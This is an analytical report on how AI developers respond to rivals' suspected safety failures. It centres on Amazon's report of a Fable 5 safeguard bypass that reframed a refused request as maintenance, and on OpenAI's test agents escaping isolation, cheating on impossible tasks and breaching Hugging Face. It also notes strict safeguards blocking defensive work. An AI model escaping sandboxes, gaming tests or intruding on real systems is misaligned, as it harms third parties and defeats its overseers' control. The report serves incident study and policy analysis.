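# How AI developers respond to rivals' suspected safety failures before independent review

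## The question and the kinds of response

A small number of companies train and release the most capable AI models. These developers, or labs, compete for the same customers and investors, and test one another's products. Sometimes one developer comes to believe that a rival's model, safeguards or practices are unsafe before anyone outside the two companies has looked at the evidence. This report calls such an unconfirmed belief a suspected safety failure. Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help or taking unauthorised actions.

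Suppose researchers at one lab find what they think is a serious jailbreak, a way of getting a rival's model to give output that its safeguards should block. The rival answers that the jailbreak works only in a few cases and that other protections would catch real misuse. The finding is now disputed evidence, which means that the accused developer or qualified outsiders contest its accuracy, interpretation or seriousness. Often they contest only its seriousness. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers reportedly got past some of the protections on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that they had found a narrow bypass, not a universal jailbreak, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

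An independent review, in which a body that neither the accuser nor the accused controls has enough access to check the claim, could settle the matter. Such a review takes time, even when the accused cooperates. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents at developers, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, as Reuters reported in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Their findings came out in August. Decisions about a running model can be made much faster. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 offline.

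Until an independent review is published, the accusing developer has to decide alone how to respond. A unilateral response is a step that one developer takes without a ruling or agreement with others. It may be an interim measure, meant to last only until a review or ruling is available, or it may have no planned end.

### Why rivals notice first, and why their word is suspect

Labs employ people full time to break models, and they can test a competitor's product with little more than an account. People outside the labs can find flaws too. In spring 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, ran covert tests on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and got usable attack information from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Judging the extent of a flaw, however,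 probably takes someone who builds such systems, and most of those people work at labs.

Developers also learn about rivals through business ties. Amazon trains its own models and is also a large cloud provider that says governments often seek its advice on security. Contractors and evaluators also move between labs. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Labs worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, and have discussed with them a ban on working at two labs at once. Knowledge of a safety flaw could spread the same way.

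One argument against trusting a lab's judgement of a rival is that the lab gains customers if the rival has to stop. The leading labs are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. Another argument is the personal history between labs. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, co-founded OpenAI and is now a bitter critic of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and that former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after arguing that Altman was commercialising AI too fast. Even proposals that name no rival attract suspicion. When Amodei called for mandatory audits and risk assessments, the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large labs can afford and start-ups cannot, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

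An honest rival can also be wrong, because it sees the model from outside. It can show that a prompt gets past the safeguards, but it usually cannot tell whether monitoring would have caught the user soon afterwards. Rivals also sometimes have a selfish reason to stay silent. GAO got past the safeguards of all four products it tested, so a lab that accuses another of having a jailbreak invites people to look for one in its own products.

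A rival's evidence can still be useful. If the rival claims that certain prompts produce certain output, anyone with access can run the prompts, so the rival's motive hardly matters. Motive matters much more when the claim is that the output is dangerous enough to justify shutting something down, because that is a judgement and can't be checked just by rerunning the prompts.

### The responses in order of force

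**Changing one's own conduct** requires no action toward the rival. A lab that hears of a failure elsewhere can check its own systems for the same fault, tighten its tests or delay a release. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found that its models had hacked three companies during tests, the earliest in April, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. Anthropic was responding to an admitted failure, but the same search would have made sense on a rumour. This response is the easiest to undo, because if the alarm is false, the lab loses only some staff time or, at worst, a few weeks on a delayed release.

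**Private notice** means telling only the rival about the suspected failure. Public examples between labs are scarce because a notice that works tends to stay private. The nearest well-known case is a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's released models and then published their findings, though neither was accusing the other. A lab can withdraw a mistaken notice with an apology. The danger is that the model keeps running while the lab waits for the rival's reply.

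A **public statement** puts pressure on the rival through customers, journalists and officials. In July 2025, for example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a published safety report. If a lab retracts its accusation, many people who read it will never see the retraction. Publishing details adds another risk, since a full description of a jailbreak also tells readers how to use it. GAO left its prompts and methods out of its report.

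A lab can use **withdrawal of service** when its rival is also its customer. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, alleging breaches of its terms of service. That dispute was contractual and commercial and had little to do with safety. The supplier can technically restore access in minutes, but by the time it does, the customer may have rebuilt its product around another model. Withdrawal is limited as a safety tool because it can stop a rival from misusing the supplier's model but does not fix the rival's own model.

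A **report to a government** can lead to legally binding action. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with US officials before the government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Once officials have the claim, they can act on it even if the accuser later says it was mistaken. Anthropic reached an agreement to bring Fable 5 back about two weeks later, but with an added safeguard that the company said would reject some harmless requests.

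Stronger responses are not always harder to reverse. Cancelling a service is a stronger act than making a public accusation, but a supplier can restore the service more easily than a lab can take back the accusation. Speaking privately to an official may have no effect, or it may lead to an order that the speaker never wanted.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A step or a harm is reversible if someone can undo it with little loss when the judgement behind it proves wrong. When evidence is disputed, either of two mistakes can lead to irreversible harm: a missed failure, which means not acting on a suspected problem that was real, or a false alarm, which means acting on one that was not real or not serious.

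Anthropic's three incidents illustrate what an unsafe system can do while nobody is checking. One model took several hundred rows of production data from a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. Another uploaded malware to a widely used registry of Python software, and the malware stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it. Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew until Anthropic went through its records. These are not missed failures in the sense above, because no rival had withheld a warning, but a missed failure would let the same kind of harm continue. Some of that harm is permanent, since a company can replace stolen credentials but cannot undo the exposure of its data.

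The opposite mistake, acting on a false alarm, harms other people. Anthropic responded to the order on Fable 5 by switching the model off worldwide, so ordinary users lost access along with any attackers. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California who studies export controls, pointed out that the order barred even Canadians and Britons employed at Anthropic from research and development. Whether the alarm behind the order was false is disputed, but these users and employees were harmed either way.

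Strict safeguards can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents, it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, blamed White House restrictions. He may be partly right, but the White House's June order did not cover Opus, which also blocked the requests. The episode is therefore better evidence that strict safeguards can hurt defenders than that the order did.

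The effect on cooperation is harder to measure. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside reviewers after a serious incident influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on OpenAI. If non-profit reviewers feel that pressure, a lab deciding whether to disclose an incident surely considers how its competitors will use the news.

### Who can review a claim now

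A measure is interim only if a review is expected to follow it. Several bodies could in principle conduct that review, and they differ mostly in how much access to information they have and who grants it.

METR has some of the deepest access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators had the right to say that this evidence had been redacted.

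OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo's team will have four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property and will choose which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

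The next group is hired auditors, such as Accenture and SecureBio, which already work with Anthropic. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have agreed to engage an external auditor by the end of December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to a government statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Each company picks its own auditor, which the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers an advantage because it avoids government licensing. In a dispute between two labs, this looks more like a defect, because the accuser has little reason to trust an auditor that the accused chose and pays.

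Governments also test AI models, but their testing bodies had difficulties in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) usually tests leading models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports, citing Politico's sources, that in September the White House asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The American counterpart, until recently the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name and is abbreviated CAISSI. It has no permanent head, and its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to the White House informally (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published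 in La Nación).

Unlike the others, GAO needed nobody's permission, but it had no access inside the companies and it was slow. It tested in spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. Even then, Anthropic argued that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products, which GAO accepted, and OpenAI asked where some details in the attack plans had come from. By the definition of independent review above, GAO is strong on independence and weak on access, and the embedded evaluators are the reverse.

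As of early December 2026, there appears to be no standing body that settles safety disputes between AI developers. None of the reviewers described here lets one lab bring a complaint against another and get a binding decision. Courts can hear contract claims, and a state can sue, as California has sued OpenAI, but neither route gives a lab a quick ruling on whether a rival's model is safe.

The closest thing to an independent reviewer now planned is a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to model it on FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees US brokers. It was meant to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic拟成立AI安全标准机构，最快年底启动* (2026), but there is no reliable confirmation that it has opened. Australia has announced a regulator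 with power to enforce independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published draft legislation. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a declaration known as the Paris call, which promises early warnings and some independent testing. Google and Meta have not signed it, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found no clear means of enforcement. For now, a lab that suspects a safety failure at a rival decides for itself where to take the claim.

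## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon told the US government about a suspected safety failure in an Anthropic model, and about a day later the model was offline everywhere. This is probably the best-documented case of one AI developer reporting another to officials before an independent review of the claim. It is also messy, because Amazon was among Anthropic's largest investors, the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and many of the details come from unnamed people close to one side or the other.

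### Launch and discovery, 9 to 11 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. By the company's account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block what looks like help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

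The US government knew about the launch in advance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies inside the Commerce Department, which would soon order the restrictions, had tested Fable and approved its launch only days beforehand. The Irish Times republished the article as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

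Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards. The most detailed public description is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave the model code containing security flaws, some already public and some planted for the test. Fable refused a direct request to look for the flaws but complied when they presented the task as ordinary maintenance. The researchers turned its output into working test scripts through several manual steps.

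It is unclear why Amazon ran these tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request and had not set out to accuse anyone. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the request.

Amazon told Anthropic first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most complete reconstruction of what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks pose to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Amazon shared the report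 itself with officials that night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The Financial Times dates Jassy's conversations to Friday, but Thursday fits better with the other accounts. On either date, Anthropic had the finding for at most about three days before officials did.

### The order of 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

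The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* starts the 90-minute deadline at the letter's arrival. This would mean the deadline was part of the order and that Anthropic missed it by about three hours. On the Axios timeline, the deadline came with an informal demand, hours before any legal order existed, and Anthropic let it pass.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence for something the general rules may not cover. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign country or foreign national. Export rules also treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered many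 of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick had not explicitly ordered a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality and had no practical way to comply except to switch the models off for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Although the order was legally interim, it had no end date. Lutnick's wording was "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026).

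### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and on Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On Thursday, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

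Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, while Fable stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, so restoring it first suggests that the jailbreak was not officials' only worry and that they cared mainly about who could use the underlying model. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

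In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

The safeguard Anthropic added was a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Anthropic also announced commitments that went well beyond this flaw, including earlier government access to its most capable models, quick notice to officials of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It did not say which of these the government had insisted on.

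### Amazon's interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. An unrealised gain on that stake added $53 billion to Amazon's income in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s stock pops on roaring cloud growth and soaring AI demand* (2026). Amazon also supplies Anthropic with chips and computing power, and offers Claude to its cloud customers. As one of the first members of Project Glasswing, Amazon was using Mythos to protect its own systems.

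Amazon is also Anthropic's rival because it makes AI models. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in another rival, OpenAI, according to MarketBeat's *AI Security Breaches Raise New Risks for Microsoft and Amazon’s Agent Push*.

These interests conflict. A long shutdown of Fable would have cost Amazon money as an investor and a supplier, even if some customers had moved to Amazon's models or OpenAI's, so it is hard to read the report as a simple attempt to hurt a competitor. Amazon may have had other reasons, such as staying on good terms with the administration or avoiding blame if somebody misused Fable on its cloud, but no public evidence supports either. Amazon was not a neutral party, and its largest visible interest was in Anthropic doing well.

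### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts differ on whether Jassy singled out Anthropic. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he described the Fable jailbreak to Bessent but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. The Financial Times likewise understood that his concerns were broad. Reuters' source, quoted in Business Standard's *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*, mentioned only security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. Both versions can be true, since Jassy could have made a general point and used Fable as the example. By Moussouris's description, however, the researchers behind the written report tested only Anthropic models (Fable, Mythos and Opus). An official who heard a general worry but received a report about one lab would naturally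 act against that lab.

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them or describe what they told the government. It is therefore unclear whether they had reproduced the bypass themselves, which would have greatly strengthened the case, or had only heard about it from Amazon, which would have added almost nothing. Some of them may also have competed with Anthropic. The number of callers is weak evidence about the flaw, though it may help explain why officials felt they had to move quickly.

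**Whether Anthropic refused to act.** On Saturday 13 June, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then issued the order "reluctantly". A senior official told Politico, in remarks relayed by IAPP, that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Sources close to Anthropic said that the government had not previously told the company that it saw Fable as a national security threat, and that it did not explain the threat when it set the deadline.

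The two versions overlap more than their tone suggests. Anthropic did not take Fable down when officials first asked, since the model was still running when the letter arrived. Amazon had sent the company the finding, and Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. But Anthropic seems not to have known why the government was treating the finding as an emergency. Anthropic also had less choice than Sacks's description suggests. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this type of problem takes weeks, so on that Friday Anthropic could satisfy the government only by withdrawing the model.

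Anthropic could have voluntarily paused Fable while it examined the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would then never have happened, though that is easy to claim afterwards. A voluntary pause might have let defenders keep using Mythos 5 and let Anthropic set the terms of Fable's return. But Anthropic would have had to accept the principle it was resisting, that a narrow bypass is reason enough to withdraw a product.

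### How serious the flaw was

The two sides broadly agree on what the researchers did but disagree about what it proves. The government has not published a technical assessment, so its view must be inferred from what officials told reporters. They regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any other model on the market, and Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's dangerous abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks described the finding as a jailbreak of those safeguards. On this view, the researchers' modest results matter little, because safeguards that fail once may fail again more seriously.

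Officials may also have had a more alarming reason to act, the suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported the White House's concern but could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The suspicion would justify much of the government's haste if it was well founded, but nobody has published evidence that it was.

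Anthropic replied on 12 June that the technique had found a small number of minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June it had run more tests, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight of the other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

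This is a strong argument about the results that Amazon obtained, because if an attacker can get the same code from a weaker model, taking Fable away doesn't keep the code from the attacker. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and no outside body appears to have published a repeat of it. It also covers only what the researchers got, and a more determined attacker might have pushed the technique further. An independent reviewer would most need to check Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The comparison also lends some support to the broader concern that Jassy reportedly raised, because if many models can produce this code, a danger that officials saw in Fable would extend to the others.

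The exploit code deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic did not mention it on 12 June and acknowledged it only on 30 June, while still describing the technique as giving access to routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic later wrote that Fable's classifiers should block exploit development and allow fixes for simple or known flaws. Amazon's finding does not fit clearly into either category, because a script that checks whether a repair works often has to attempt the attack, and so can look much like a simple exploit.

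Moussouris, who co-wrote international standards for handling software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, sided with Anthropic and went further. In her judgement, the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because they had asked for and received the kind of help that defenders need every day. Anthropic accepted that there had been a bypass but called it minor. Anthropic's account seems more accurate. Fable refused a request and then did much the same work when it was described differently, so the safeguard did not hold, whether or not the work was dangerous.

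Her review is valuable because she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report when she wrote. But it was not independent by the definition used here, because Anthropic chose her and gave her the document, and her post describes reading the research without rerunning it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an excerpt posted by Willison (2026). That removes one possible conflict of interest, but a reviewer chosen by one side was still unlikely to settle the argument, however expert she was. The administration distrusted her for a different reason. An official called her a "radical Democrat", according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, and the same source suggested that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse.

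She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is correct, she was partly wrong, because the company's new classifier blocks the specific technique nearly every time. But it does so by refusing more legitimate coding work, the drawback she had warned about.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, later about 100, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter is good evidence of what defenders thought they were losing, but much weaker evidence about the flaw itself.

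Part of the difficulty was that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with input from its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy the technique is to find. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would probably fall in that category. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic, the company accused, led the drafting after the dispute, and the scale's first test rests on the argument the company had been making.

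As of early December 2026, no official or independent body appears to have published a finding on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published that judgement itself. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording refers to the risk of the models reaching the wrong users after the changes and leaves open whether the original alarm was justified.

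### Amazon's decision to report

Amazon did several things right. It told Anthropic before it told the government. It took technical evidence that others could check to people with the power to investigate, and it didn't publish a method that attackers could copy. If officials had asked for its opinion of the model, as Politico's source claimed, keeping quiet about a known bypass would have been hard to defend. Amazon also had reason to think its finding might be serious, because Anthropic had described unrestricted Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. A company in that position can reasonably report a finding before it is certain and let the government weigh the national security implications.

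The main criticism concerns how Amazon reported the problem. Anthropic had a few days at most to respond, far less than security researchers usually give a software maker before publishing a flaw, although telling a government in private is a milder step than publishing. A chief executive also took the warning to the Treasury Secretary, outside the technical channel that had tested Fable before launch. If Moussouris's description is complete, the report also lacked the most important comparison, between Fable and other labs' models. Running the same tests on a few of those models should not have taken long, and it would have shown officials from the start whether the problem was specific to Fable or common across the industry.

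Whether Jassy expected export controls is unknown. He almost certainly knew about the hostility between Anthropic and the administration, as Herrera and Nolan point out, so he had reason to expect that officials might read the report in the worst light. That is a reason to include more context but a poor reason to stay silent, because a lab that hid safety findings from any government that disliked its rival would also be making a political decision.

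### The government's decision to act

Amazon had no power to take Fable offline, and its report did not oblige the government to do so. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI and confirmed that there had been no review across government departments.

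Events before the launch make his claim easier to believe. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls. After officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told the officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. On this reading, Amazon's report prompted an order that parts of the government already wanted. That would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which a bypass of Fable's safeguards hardly affected.

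The best case for the order rests on how little the government knew that Friday. Fable had been public for three days. If the bypass did give access to Mythos's abilities, hostile intelligence services could have used it at once, and no later order could have undone the attacks. Officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal. The executive order on AI signed earlier that month gave them no way to stop a release, so they used a power they did have. They lifted the controls within three weeks, and the model returned to the public with safeguards that blocked the reported technique.

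The case against the order is that it did not match the problem well. It did not cover other models, although Anthropic was arguing that they could do the same things. It barred allied governments and foreign employees, but in principle Americans could have kept using the bypass if Anthropic had been able to distinguish them from foreign users. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allies needed the models for their own cyber defence. The order's legality was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

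Politics also made the decision harder to interpret. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut the denial when he wrote that every passing day proved his department right to have thrown the company out. Outsiders therefore cannot treat the order as neutral evidence of danger, especially without a published assessment, though none of this shows that officials invented the security concern.

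The shutdown mostly harmed people outside the dispute. British hospitals, companies and researchers were among the users who lost access to Fable, according to Al Carns, a member of parliament. Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those not on the approved list waited longer. Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Moussouris titled a later post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Nobody has shown publicly that the shutdown prevented an attack, though a prevented attack would be hard to see.

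Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe model, but said this power should come from a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The Commerce Department could have responded less drastically by asking CAISI to test Amazon's technique on Fable and several competing models over a few days, while Anthropic monitored for attempts to use it. Whether that delay was an acceptable risk depends on what officials knew about Chinese access, which they have not disclosed.

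The order also changed what a private report can lead to. One person familiar with events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government soon asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict their models if they do not follow the voluntary process. A developer that reports a rival's jailbreak to Washington can no longer assume that officials will treat the report as background information.

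## Rivals' reactions to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI admitted the breach about a week later, so its rivals knew it had happened. They still had to decide whether the same thing might be happening in their own tests, and independent reviewers published nothing for another five weeks. Anthropic, whose response is the best documented, searched its own records, found failures there and suspended part of its work. It did not call on OpenAI to stop anything.

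### The breach and the admission

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits through weaknesses in an internal tool for installing software, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. Many of their tasks may have been impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat, first inside OpenAI's systems and then on outside services.

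Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. OpenAI staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI made the link public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

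In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents posting on a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Staff rebuilt the tool and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on. If OpenAI had understood the problem in May and told other labs, Anthropic might have started looking for it two months sooner.

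### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic began reviewing its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. On the first day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

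OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, but Anthropic halted the tests only when it found evidence there. Because it searched before stopping, a false alarm would have caused little disruption. If Anthropic had waited for an independent review of OpenAI, the tests would have continued and the victims would have remained uninformed until at least late August.

The malware that Claude uploaded to the Python registry ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. All three incidents happened in test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.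 Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to break out of its test environment to reach the internet.

OpenAI's case also influenced Anthropic's repairs. Better configuration would have prevented Anthropic's own incidents, but Anthropic decided to strengthen isolation as well because OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw to leave a sealed environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen. It also recommends that outside testers cut off internet access by default, state the limits of the exercise in the prompt, and check that every task has a solution.

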